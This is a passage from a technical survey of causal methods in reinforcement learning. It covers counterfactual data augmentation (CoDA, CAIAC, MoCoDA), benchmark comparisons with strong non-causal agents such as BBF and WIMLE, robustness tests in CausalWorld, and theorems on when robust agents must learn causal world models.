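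In the factored MDPs discussed earlier, each variable's next value depends on the same few variables in every state. Objects seldom behave this way. In billiards, any ball can hit any other, so a graph for the whole game must link every pair of balls, and it doesn't reduce the data an agent needs. At most moments, however, few balls are touching. Pitis and colleagues therefore use local causal models, whose graphs apply only to part of the state space, such as the states in which two balls are far apart.

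### Swapping objects between transitions

CoDA starts from a store of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It also needs a mask, a function that takes a state and an action and returns a list of which objects, and which parts of the action, influence which objects during that step. It then works as follows:

1. Pick two stored transitions and compute the mask for each.
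2. In each transition, group together the objects and parts of the action that influence one another.
3. Choose a group that is independent of everything else in both transitions.
4. Copy that group's state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
5. Compute the mask for the new combination, and discard it if the copied group is no longer independent.
6. Recompute the reward and add the new transition to the training data.

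A standard model-free method then trains on the real and recombined transitions together.

If the replay buffer holds 1,000 transitions of two objects that never interact, CoDA can pair any recorded move of the first object with any recorded move of the second, giving 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairings, including the 1,000 originals. With three such objects, there are a billion combinations. In general, n transitions of m independent groups allow n^m combinations.

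These pairings are less useful than a million real transitions, because the learner still has only 1,000 examples of how each object moves. If the two objects happened to move together in the original data, a neural network that receives the whole state may use the second object to predict the first, even though it is irrelevant. The pairings help by removing that correlation.

CoDA also doesn't have to infer the noise behind an outcome, which was difficult for the hindsight methods because many causal models fit the same data. Each object's recorded move already includes the effect of the noise. However, the noise must be independent for each object. If a gust of wind blows two balls left in one transition and right in another, swapping one ball's move between them creates a transition in which the same gust blows the balls in opposite directions.

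A missed collision produces a false transition. Suppose a red ball rolls along a track from 40 cm to 50 cm and hits a blue ball resting at 50 cm, and the blue ball ends the step at 55 cm. If the mask misses the contact, CoDA may copy the blue ball's movement into a transition where the red ball is at the far end of the track, so the blue ball starts moving with nothing touching it. The opposite mistake occurs if CoDA combines the red ball's roll with a blue ball that stayed at 45 cm in another transition, because the red ball then passes through the blue one. Step 5 should catch this case, but it relies on the same mask.

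Swaps can fail even without a collision. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within each room, the floor's condition is independent of how objects move. But if CoDA copies a slide recorded on the ice into the dry room, the resulting transition is false. The method therefore also requires each group to follow the same laws in both transitions.

### What CoDA gained

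Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA in three settings. In the first, the agent learned online in a two-dimensional world of four bouncing shapes and had to move one to four of them to fixed targets. CoDA made the training data about eight times larger for TD3, a model-free method for continuous actions. With the simulator's true mask, CoDA learned fastest on every task. With a learned mask, it did less well but still outperformed TD3 alone. The network that learned the mask also needed its own training data, about 42,000 transitions collected beforehand with a random policy.

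A third agent used the same network as an ordinary world model and trained on its predictions, as in Dyna, but it performed poorly. A network can therefore be accurate enough to identify which objects interact but not to predict where they will go. However, each method had only three runs.

The second setting was a simulated game of Pong in which the agent could learn only from a fixed batch of data. CoDA learned both the mask and the reward function from this batch. The comparison method, MBPO, trains seven networks to predict transitions and uses them to generate extra data. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over ten runs. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points.

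| Real transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA, 1 new per real | With CoDA, 3 new per real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

With 50,000 real transitions, CoDA did slightly better than the plain learner with 100,000. The gain shrank as real data increased, from about 44 percentage points at 50,000 transitions to about 10 at 250,000.

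Adding five new transitions per real one usually worked slightly worse than adding three. Pitis and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the data. CoDA recombines only objects that are not interacting, so collisions become rarer in the enlarged dataset. If two objects collide in 5% of real transitions and CoDA makes the dataset eight times as large, the share of transitions with a collision falls to about 0.6%.

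In the third setting, a simulated robot arm pushed or slid pucks to goals that changed from episode to episode. The baseline already used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up. Adding CoDA roughly doubled its sample efficiency across five runs. This time Pitis and colleagues wrote the mask by hand, treating objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart.

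### Measuring what the agent can influence

That rule mattered a great deal. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, ran CoDA with a learned mask on a similar pushing task, and it did worse than no augmentation. The mask came from the attention weights of a transformer neural network, which did not recover the true pattern of influences, so much of the new data was physically impossible.

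Their own method, CAIAC, asks a narrower question. It assumes that objects almost never affect each other directly, so it only has to find out which objects the agent can affect at a given moment. The measure it uses, which Seitzer and others introduced in 2021, is called causal action influence. For object j in state s,

C_j(s) = E_a [ D( P(s′_j | s, a) ‖ P(s′_j | s) ) ]

Here s′_j is the object's next state, the average is over the actions the policy might take, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the policy pushes left or right with equal probability. If a cube is within reach and always moves the way the agent pushes, knowing the action raises the probability of the actual outcome from 1/2 to 1, so the influence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the cube is out of reach, knowing the action doesn't change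 the probabilities of its next state, so the influence is zero.

CAIAC estimates these distributions with a neural network that predicts a mean and a variance for each object. If an object's influence is below a chosen threshold, CAIAC swaps its record with one from another transition in which the same object's influence was also low. CAIAC skips CoDA's final check, so a small share of the transitions it accepts are impossible.

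The main test used recorded demonstrations of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The demonstrations followed only a few fixed sequences, such as opening the microwave before switching on the light, so a learner could easily learn to treat the open microwave as a condition for using the light. At test time, Armengol Urpí and colleagues put each object not involved in the task into a random state half the time. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

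| Task | CAIAC | CoDA, learned mask | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bottom burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sliding cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Light switch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gains are very large for two tasks and small or absent for the rest. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations did not include the arm movements needed to begin some of these tasks from the starting position. Swapping objects can't supply those movements because it never produces new ones.

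In the pushing task, which had two cubes and 20,000 recorded attempts, CAIAC and the learner without augmentation performed about equally well on the full data, but CAIAC was clearly better when both had only a fifth of it. The test conditions matched the training data, so the result concerns sample efficiency and not only robustness to unfamiliar arrangements.

### Exploring where actions have effects

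An agent that collects its own data can use the same measure to guide exploration. Early in training, a robot arm that moves at random spends most of its time in empty space and learns almost nothing about the cube it is supposed to lift. A small bonus reward equal to C_j(s) encourages the arm to move where it can affect the cube, so more of its experience involves contact.

This measure of influence also has limits. A policy that always takes the same action in a state has zero measured influence there, since knowing the action adds no information, so the agent has to keep varying its actions. The network also can't detect influence until its training data includes a few cases of the arm moving the cube by accident. And the agent earns the same kind of bonus for effects that don't help with the task, such as knocking over an irrelevant cup. Khorasani and colleagues' subgoal learner, described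 earlier, deals with this last problem by measuring influence on the final goal.

### Replacing recorded parts with a factored model

CoDA can only reuse moves that it has recorded, and only for groups that are completely separate. Suppose a robot holds a long hook that can push either of two boxes. Both boxes depend on the hook, so CoDA can't take the first box from one transition and the second from another when the hook was in different places. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, address this by learning a model that predicts each box from only the hook and that box. Their method has three steps:

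1. Generate new combinations of states and actions in which each small set of related variables, such as the hook and one box, looks like something in the data.
2. Predict the next state with a model that follows the mask, so that each object's prediction uses only the variables that influence it at that moment.
3. Compute the rewards for the new task and train on the result.

Pitis and colleagues prove that a locally factored model can need far fewer samples than an unfactored one. For example, a problem might have 20,000 states, 100 actions, and two regions of the state space, each with its own graph and two separate mechanisms. The unfactored model then needs 40 billion samples and the factored one 800,000, leaving out constants and factors common to both bounds. The theorem assumes that the variables divide about equally well in every region, which excludes a region where every variable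 affects every other.

The agent's policy may not generalise to new combinations even when its model does. In pool, two distant balls move independently for the next moment, but the best shot may depend on where they will meet several seconds later. MoCoDA therefore trains the policy directly on the new combinations.

Pitis and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a square arena from one corner to the opposite one. The recorded paths ran only along two of the sides. The researchers compared an ordinary network with a factored one that followed the mask. On data like the recordings, the ordinary network had the lower prediction error (0.14 against 0.23, both multiplied by 100). On new combinations, its error rose to 0.95, while the factored network's rose only to 0.33. The ordinary network's extra inputs thus slightly improved its predictions on familiar states but made them much worse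 on unfamiliar ones.

An agent trained on the recordings with TD3-BC, a version of TD3 for fixed data, took an average of 40.0 steps to cross the arena. The average was 21.0 with MoCoDA and 21.4 with the original CoDA, so the learned model added little in this simple task. Even training on randomly drawn states and actions, with next states from the model, lowered the average to 26.1.

The hook task was harder. In the recordings, the robot swept exactly one of the two boxes to a side of the table, and the new task was to sweep both. The results table gives percentage success rates over three runs for two offline learning methods.

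| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced for the task | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| MoCoDA, with an unfactored model | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced, with an unfactored model | 15.3 | 26.0 |

The last two rows make this one of the more informative experiments on causal structure, because they change only the model and keep the learning methods and the way of generating new situations from the rows above. On the rebalanced data, following the mask raised TD3-BC's success rate from 26% to 84%. Without rebalancing, the rate rose only from 29.3% to 38.7%. Rebalancing also used advance knowledge of the task, because Pitis and colleagues spread the training data evenly over the positions of the two boxes.

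### Changing the action instead of the objects

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) treat the whole state as one unit, so it need not divide into separate objects. They train a structural causal model s′ = f(s, a, u) and a second network that recovers the noise u from a recorded transition. To create a new transition, they keep s and u, pick another action at random, and compute the next state.

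This again raises the question of which causal model is right. Lu and colleagues assume that f always increases, or always decreases, as u increases, so the counterfactual outcome keeps its rank. If a patient's blood pressure fell more than it does in 80% of similar patients on one dose, the model predicts that on another dose it would also fall more than it does in 80% of similar patients on that dose. All models that satisfy the assumption give this answer, but the data can't show whether the assumption holds. It fails if patients who respond unusually well to one dose respond unusually badly to the other.

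Their first experiment used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added noise, increased the number of actions from two to eleven, and trained on 50 to 250 recorded trials of 20 steps each. Their method earned more reward than all the alternatives at every data size, and its lead was largest with little data. The alternatives included a learner without augmentation, three ordinary world models that generated extra data for the same learner, and three established methods.

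Deng and colleagues see the explicit noise variable as the difference between this approach and ordinary model-based learning, but the CartPole result doesn't isolate its effect. Buesing and colleagues showed that, with a correct model, recovered noise and freshly drawn noise produce the same transitions on average. The causal model also used a more flexible type of network than the three ordinary models. Two of those described outcomes with Gaussian distributions or mixtures of them, and the third was deterministic. Some of the causal model's advantage may have come from a better fit.

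In a second experiment, gravity varied between trials across five strengths, from Pluto's to Jupiter's. A version of the method estimated a hidden factor from the last few steps, grouped similar trials, and learned a separate policy for each group. It outperformed the competing methods at every strength, but those methods had to use a single policy for all five.

Lu and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records of 15,656 patients with sepsis. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the physicians' decisions, so they conclude that it could increase survival time. This estimate is the only evidence, since no patient received the recommended treatments, and they acknowledge that only a real-world experiment could verify the effect. The method also assumes that the noise is independent of the treatment given the recorded variables. This assumption would fail if a doctor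 chose treatments using information missing from the 46 recorded variables, as in the clinic example.

*ACAMDA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first infers from the data which variables influence which over time, then uses this structure to guide the generation of new counterfactual transitions. It doesn't need recordings from an expert. According to *Counterfactual-based Data Augmentation for Control*, a web page about the method, ACAMDA performs about as well as leading model-based methods when the test environment matches the training environment, and has a clear advantage only when the two differ. This would make sense if the structure helps mainly by removing coincidental correlations, which do no harm until the environment changes and they no longer hold.

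*Counterfactual experience augmented off-policy reinforcement learning* (2025) generates extra transitions with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it with some randomness. The method suits environments with a bisimulation property, in which states are equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states.

### Models that drop irrelevant inputs

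A learner can also use causal structure to simplify the state before it learns a task. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) addresses a problem with ordinary world models, which are dense, meaning that they use every variable to predict every other. Its method tests which variables and actions are necessary for predicting each variable and removes the other inputs. It then keeps only the variables that the agent can change, directly or indirectly, and those that it can't change but that alter the effect of its actions.

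Wang and colleagues' method simplifies the state by keeping only the variables an agent can change and those that affect what its actions do. For a robot that opens doors, it would keep the door's angle, which the robot can change, and whether the door is locked, which determines what a push will do even if the robot can't change it. It would drop the clock on the wall. In two simulated environments, they found that the model and the policies trained with it generalised well to unseen states, and that learning from the simplified state was more sample-efficient than learning from the full state.

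The method simplifies the state without using the reward, so the simplified state can be reused across many tasks. However, this also means that it keeps every variable the agent can control, including a drawer that the current task never involves. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore proposes also learning the reward function and deriving a smaller set of variables for each task.

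*Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient IoT Channel Access* (Arun, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) applies a causal dynamics model to wireless communication. One or two sensors must deliver data packets to a gateway over a shared channel that loses half of all packets. If both sensors transmit at once, their packets collide. Each sensor receives a reward of −1 per time step until the task is complete, so faster delivery gives a higher total reward. The learner collects real episodes, fits a model in which each variable depends only on its causes, and trains a policy on the real data plus simulated runs of six steps.

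| Sensors | Interactions needed, tabular Q-learning | Interactions needed, causal model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,500 | 12,500 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 243,100 | 126,700 | 47.9% |

These are the interactions needed to reach 95% of the best reward. The two savings average about 57%, although Arun and colleagues report 58%. With two sensors and a limit of 32 steps per episode, the causal learner reached an average reward of −13.5, and Q-learning reached −27.

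The baseline, tabular Q-learning, is weak. Unlike it, the causal learner uses neural networks that generalise between situations, trains on simulated experience, and has a causal graph. Any of these differences could explain its better sample efficiency. Arun and colleagues derive an exponential advantage over a model without causal structure, but they didn't include such a model in the experiment. They also describe the method in their conclusion as discovering causal graphs, but in the experiment they supplied the graph and the networks learned only the equations.

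### What the experimenters supplied

The other simulations also gave the learner part of the answer.

| Experiment | Variables describing the state | Which variables influence which |
|---|---|---|
| CoDA, bouncing shapes | Supplied | Taken from the simulator, or learned |
| CoDA, Pong | Supplied | Learned |
| CoDA, robot arm | Supplied | Supplied as a 10 cm rule |
| CAIAC, kitchen and cubes | Supplied | Agent's influence learned; none assumed between objects |
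| MoCoDA, arena and hook | Supplied | Supplied |
| Lu and colleagues, CartPole | Supplied | Not needed, because the state stays whole |
| Arun and colleagues, wireless channel | Supplied | Supplied |

Every learner in the table received a list of meaningful quantities, such as the position of each cube. A camera doesn't provide such a list. If a network compresses an image into numbers that each mix the positions of several objects, swapping one number between two transitions changes all of those objects and may produce an impossible scene. Pitis and colleagues treat finding the objects and learning the mask as open problems separate from MoCoDA.

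The gain from the hand-written 10 cm rule is the one most clearly due to supplied knowledge, since the learned mask made results worse in the later pushing experiment. Pong is the best evidence that a learner can find out for itself which objects influence each other, but it had only three objects, two paddles and a ball.

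## Comparisons with strong learners that have no causal graph

A lookup-table learner is easy to beat because it has to learn about every situation separately. Neural networks can generalise between situations without a causal graph because they tend to give similar values to similar inputs. To show what causal structure adds, an experiment therefore has to compare a causal method with a well-tuned neural network that has the same data and information about the task.

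### A replay buffer as a model

Many deep reinforcement learning agents keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) that such a buffer works much like a learned model. They define planning as using more computation, without more data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. Replaying old transitions fits this definition, though researchers usually call such agents model-free.

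Suppose a model of a deterministic environment reproduces every recorded transition exactly. If the agent queries the model only at states and actions in the replay buffer, the model returns transitions the agent already had, so the agent's updates are the same as with replay. A model that makes mistakes should do no better.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested this idea on 26 Atari video games. Kaiser and others had introduced SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy entirely on transitions from a learned model, and found that it needed much less experience than Rainbow, a model-free agent with a replay buffer. However, Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million interactions. It trained on one batch of 32 transitions for every four interactions, and it started only after 20,000 interactions, a fifth of SimPLe's entire budget.

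van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow train after every interaction and start after 1,600. They also had it add up 20 steps of real reward, instead of 3, before relying on an estimated value.

| | SimPLe | Adjusted Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions per game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Training samples | 15.2 million from the model | 3.2 million from the buffer |

The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 interactions, and its median was about 25% higher by the end. It did better in 17 of the 26 games and needed less computation. SimPLe's advantage disappeared once Rainbow had suitable settings, but the two agents differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

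A learned model can also make training unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states, no rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent estimates the states' values as w and 2w, where w is a learned weight whose correct value is 0. Suppose both states are equally likely to come next, whatever the current state. The average value of the next state is then 1.5w, or 1.485w after discounting. If w is positive, an update at the first state raises it, because 1.485w is more than w, and an update at the second lowers it, because 1.485w is less than 2w. If more than about 68% of updates are at the first state, w grows without limit, even though the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. For linear value estimates like these, they prove that replaying whole episodes uniformly avoids the problem.

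The comparison between replay and models is limited because a replay buffer contains nothing about states and actions that never occurred. CoDA and the hindsight methods create transitions of this kind. van Hasselt and colleagues also expect models to help an agent search ahead from its current state before acting, or work backwards from a result to the states that could have led to it. In a small grid world with four rooms, their agent needed fewer steps the further ahead it searched.

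*The Benefits Of Model-based Generalization In Reinforcement Learning* contains a theorem on why a model can generalise better than directly learned values. Learning a model first can rule out more of the possible value functions than applying the Bellman equation to the data. Suppose a button always moves a robot the same unknown distance along a track, and the rewards are known. One press reveals what the button does everywhere, whereas the Bellman equation for that press only relates the values of two positions. As with factored MDPs, the saving in data depends on an assumption, in this case that the distance never varies.

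### Which agents lead when data are limited

The standard test is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games, or roughly two hours of human play per game (*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, 2026). SimPLe and the adjusted Rainbow were early leaders. By July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, which learns a model and searches through possible futures before every action, as the state of the art. The paper also singled out Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), a model-free agent with a large network.

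*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combines five BBF networks into an agent called MeanQ-BBF. The table compares it with older agents, whose scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026). A score of 0 means random play and 1 means average human play. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of a few very easy games.

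| Agent | Trains on simulated experience? | Interquartile mean | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (enhanced) | No | 0.35 | *NASDAQ* |
| SPR | No | 0.43 | *NASDAQ* |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 0.54 | *NASDAQ* |
| BBF | No | 0.84 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| BBF, about five times larger | No | 0.72 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| MeanQ-BBF | No | 0.96 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |

MeanQ-BBF beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games. To save computation, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran both agents with fewer updates per interaction than BBF's best setting. They also didn't test EfficientZero V2, so their result doesn't settle which agent now leads.

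In continuous control, an agent sets quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. *WIMLE* (2026) compares agents on simulated dogs and humanoids, some of the hardest bodies to control in a standard test suite. The table gives interquartile means on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Learned world model? | 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMLE | Yes | 0.140 | 0.389 | 0.803 | 0.897 |
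| BRO | No | 0.086 | 0.290 | 0.355 | 0.864 |
| SimBaV2 | No | 0.082 | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.808 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.302 | 0.527 |
| SAC | No | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

WIMLE needed about half as much experience as SimBaV2 to reach a score of 0.8. But the model-free agents BRO and SimBaV2 both did much better than TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which use world models, so WIMLE's success doesn't show that world models are better in general.

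None of these leading agents uses an explicit causal graph, a separate record of which variables affect which. They still learn about the effects of actions, and this knowledge is causal in the interventional sense described earlier because they learn it from their own actions. Even BBF, which counts as model-free, is also trained to predict a compressed description of future states. Atari agents receive images rather than a list of objects, so these benchmarks don't test whether a graph would help an agent that had such a list.

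### Where the savings come from

Much of the improvement comes from training more on the same data. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per interaction. DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent, used a ratio of 0.25, which gives 25,000 updates over 100,000 interactions. For the same number of interactions, BBF makes 200,000 updates at a ratio of 2 and 800,000 at a ratio of 8, its best setting.

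This many updates can damage the network. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few weights can grow very large while most barely change, leaving the network less able to learn from new data. BBF counters such problems by periodically resetting part of its network and slightly shrinking its weights during training. These measures matter more than size, since simply making BBF about five times larger lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72.

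MeanQ-BBF divides a similar number of weights among five largely separate networks and averages their value estimates. If the networks' errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the variance to a fifth of a single network's. In practice the errors are partly correlated, so Feigenbaum and colleagues gave each network its own buffer and priorities for choosing transitions.

World-model agents save experience differently, by doing most of their trial and error in simulation.

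Generalisation between similar states can also cause errors that a lookup table would not make. In the same 2026 paper on deep Q-learning, Chen, Wang and colleagues describe how the update after a reward can raise the action's value in both the current state and the next one, because the two look similar. The next update then uses this inflated value in its target. If the agent keeps replaying one transition with reward r, the action's value can approach r/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the reward when γ is 0.99.

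The evidence offered is that in the game *Alien* the highest-valued next action was unusually often the same as the previous one. But moving in the same direction twice in a row is often right in such games, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the values were wrong.

All these techniques require extra computation. MeanQ-BBF took about 8 times as much processor time as BBF, and the enlarged BBF took 14 times as much. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) found that BBF and EfficientZero V2 use fewer frames than its own agent but take longer to reach a given score. Researchers comparing a causal method with a neural network therefore need to match the number of updates as well as the amount of data.

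### Adding a causal bound to a standard learner

Fiskus and Shaham (2025), in *Turning Sand to Gold*, add an idea from causal inference to standard deep learners, without using a graph. A replay buffer contains actions chosen by older versions of the policy, but the agent would ideally train on fresh data from its current policy. They treat each policy as a medical treatment and derive an upper bound:

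loss on fresh data ≤ loss on buffer data + ψ + δ

ψ measures how far the agent's current value estimates are from those it made when it chose the recorded actions. Fiskus and Shaham treat δ as a constant, although it compares returns under the old and new policies and so depends on the policy the agent is learning. Agents normally discard their old estimates, but the new method, SUFT, stores them in the buffer and adds λψ to the training loss, where λ is an adjustable weight.

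To see what this does, let y be the target for one transition, Q_old the stored estimate and Q the new one. With squared errors, the loss is

(y − Q)² + λ(Q_old − Q)²

and the best estimate is Q = (y + λQ_old)/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, this is halfway between the target and the old estimate. In practice, then, the extra term slows changes in the agent's estimates. It doesn't calculate what an untried action would have led to, and it might help simply by damping the effect of noisy targets.

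The proof doesn't cover the main experiments either. It requires a loss L for which

L(x, y) − L(x′, y′) ≤ L(x, x′) + L(y, y′)

Absolute error meets this condition but squared error does not. If x = 3, x′ = 2 and y = y′ = 0, squared error gives 9 − 4 = 5 on the left and 1 on the right. Fiskus and Shaham nevertheless obtained better results with squared error. With the model-free method PPO, SUFT beat the baseline in 50 of 57 Atari games using squared error and in 40 using absolute error.

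The term still produced large gains. For DQN with a buffer of 4,000 transitions, it raised the average score after 400,000 steps from 25% to 63% of human level, with less than 1% more computation. Double DQN, an older correction for inflated value estimates, reached 42%. λ didn't need precise tuning, because PPO improved on average with all 16 values that Fiskus and Shaham tried. However, they chose the best value using the same games on which they reported the results.

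The paper's headline figure is much less informative. It gives SUFT's reward as 2,427% of the baseline's on average, after subtracting random play's score from both. In *James Bond*, the baseline scored 34.0, random play 33.5 and SUFT 363, which gives a ratio of about 65,900%. This game accounts for about 85% of the average. Without it, the average is about 380%, and the median over all 32 games is about 200%. The calculation leaves out the other 25 games because, in each, at least one of the two agents did no better than random play.

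The baseline was also weak by current standards. *NASDAQ* reports that SPR averaged 65% of human level after only 100,000 interactions, although on 26 games instead of 57. SUFT improved DQN, but it may not improve BBF, which already has several ways to keep training stable.

### Robots in changed conditions

The comparisons above test agents in the environment where they learned, but causal knowledge may help more when part of the environment changes, as with the replaced machine in the ring.

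CausalWorld is a simulated robot with three fingers that has to move blocks into a target shape. Researchers can change the blocks' mass, size and position, the target and the friction of the floor. He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, used it to test an agent called CausalCF. This agent first trains a network on counterfactual predictions:

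1. A robot acts for 30 steps, and the network receives a record of what happened.
2. The experimenters change the target.
3. The network predicts what will happen next, using a summary of the first record.
4. The simulator runs the changed case, and the network learns from its errors.

The summary is a list of numbers that should capture lasting facts, such as how heavy a block is. CausalCF adds it to the observations of SAC, a standard model-free method, and updates the summary as training continues. He and colleagues compared four agents on a pushing task:

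| Agent | Target varies during training? | Counterfactual summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | No | No |
| SAC with varied targets | Yes | No |
| CausalCF, fixed summary | Yes | Yes |
| CausalCF, updated summary | Yes | Yes |

The score is the share of the target's volume that the blocks fill. Plain SAC exceeded 0.9 after about 1.5 million steps, but it had the easiest training conditions. With varied targets, SAC reached about 0.8 after 7 million steps, while CausalCF exceeded 0.9.

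He and colleagues then tested each agent under 12 sets of conditions, with 200 episodes in each. Seven kept every variable within the training ranges, and five used new ranges. CausalCF with an updated summary matched or beat every other agent in 10 of the 12, so it did so in at least three of the five with new ranges. But every agent did worse in the new ranges, and changing the blocks' starting positions lowered every agent's scores. Training with varied targets made SAC more robust even without a causal summary.

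All four agents received the positions and properties of the objects directly, so this information didn't give CausalCF an unfair advantage. However, its counterfactual network learned from the actions of a robot that had already been trained for the task. This initial phase took only 35,000 steps by a rough count, but that excludes the experience needed to train that robot. A fairer baseline would include a summary learned from the same recordings by ordinary prediction.

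It is also unclear why the summary helps. He et al. describe adding the same summary to every observation until the next update. If it does stay fixed, it can't indicate whether the current block is heavy or light. They also don't report how many training runs they did, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gain.

A second test reused the summary from the pushing task to train a new agent to pick up blocks. This agent exceeded 0.9 in training, compared with about 0.8 for an agent without the summary, but it did at least as well in only 8 of the 12 test conditions. If the two agents were equally good and the conditions were independent, the agent with the summary would win in at least 8 of the 12 about 19% of the time.

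### When the designer removes the misleading clue

A neural network can also fail when its environment changes because it relies on a coincidence. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny California, which might learn to associate a blue sky with safety. Their survey introduces 11 environments to test for such problems, including versions of the pole-balancing task CartPole with an irrelevant feature and altered physics.

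CausalPPO eliminated between 99.8% and 100% of the performance gap caused by irrelevant features. But the agent is built to ignore these features, so the result doesn't show that it can discover which features are irrelevant. The fair comparison would be ordinary PPO with the same features deleted. If that did equally well, the benefit would come from the designer's knowledge, not the causal algorithm.

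Another agent, CAE-PPO, uses the course of an episode to infer a hidden factor that affects both actions and rewards. It closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and an "oracle" used as the upper reference, which suggests that it performed about as well as the oracle. The test is more demanding because CAE-PPO has to infer the factor itself. But a network with a memory of earlier steps could also learn to do this without a causal model, so it would be a stronger baseline than a standard agent that sees only the present observation.

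## Theorems on when an agent must have learned how the world works

An agent without an explicit causal graph may have learned the same information in another form. Several recent theorems prove that any agent with certain abilities must have learned a model of its environment, regardless of its design or training.

Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always choosing the same action, so the theorem does not prove that any good controller of a system must have a model of it, although people often cite it as proof of this.

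### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision, possibly after observing part of its environment, and then receives a utility. The utility depends on the decision and on environment variables that form a causal graph. Someone changes the environment by intervening on these variables and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then choose well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a certain treatment.

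They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every change in a large set, its choices determine the causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility directly or indirectly. The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that the utility depends on. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a robot does not.
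- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment.
- The agent copes with all local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it at a constant or adding 2 to it. It also copes with random mixtures of these interventions.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the utility function and the list of variables.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment with randomly drawn probabilities and utilities has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is an environment where a variable affects only another variable's spread around its average, and the utility depends only on that average.

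### How choices reveal a causal model

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to send a mechanic to a remote pump. It earns 1 for sending a mechanic to a leaking pump or for leaving a sound one alone, and 0 otherwise. The pump leaks with probability 0.8 when the pressure is high. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it as follows:

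1. Tell the agent that someone has set the pressure to high. The agent sends a mechanic.
2. Tell the agent that someone has sealed the pump so that it can't leak. The agent doesn't send a mechanic.
3. Tell the agent that the first change has happened with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Raise q from 0 to 1 and note when the agent starts sending a mechanic.

The chance of a leak in step 3 is 0.8q, so the agent should switch when this reaches 1/2, at q = 0.625. If the observer sees the agent switch there, the leak probability must be 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

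The observer then repeats the procedure with the pressure set to low. If the leak probability is now 0.3 instead of 0.8, setting the pressure changes the chance of a leak, so pressure is a cause of leaks. The observer can also work back to what affects the pressure. Suppose opening a valve affects leaks only through the pressure, and the agent's choices with the valve open imply a leak probability of 0.75. If h is the probability of high pressure when the valve is open, then 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.75, so h is 0.9. The observer never has to measure the pressure or look for a leak. The general proof works back from the utility in the same way, one variable at a time.

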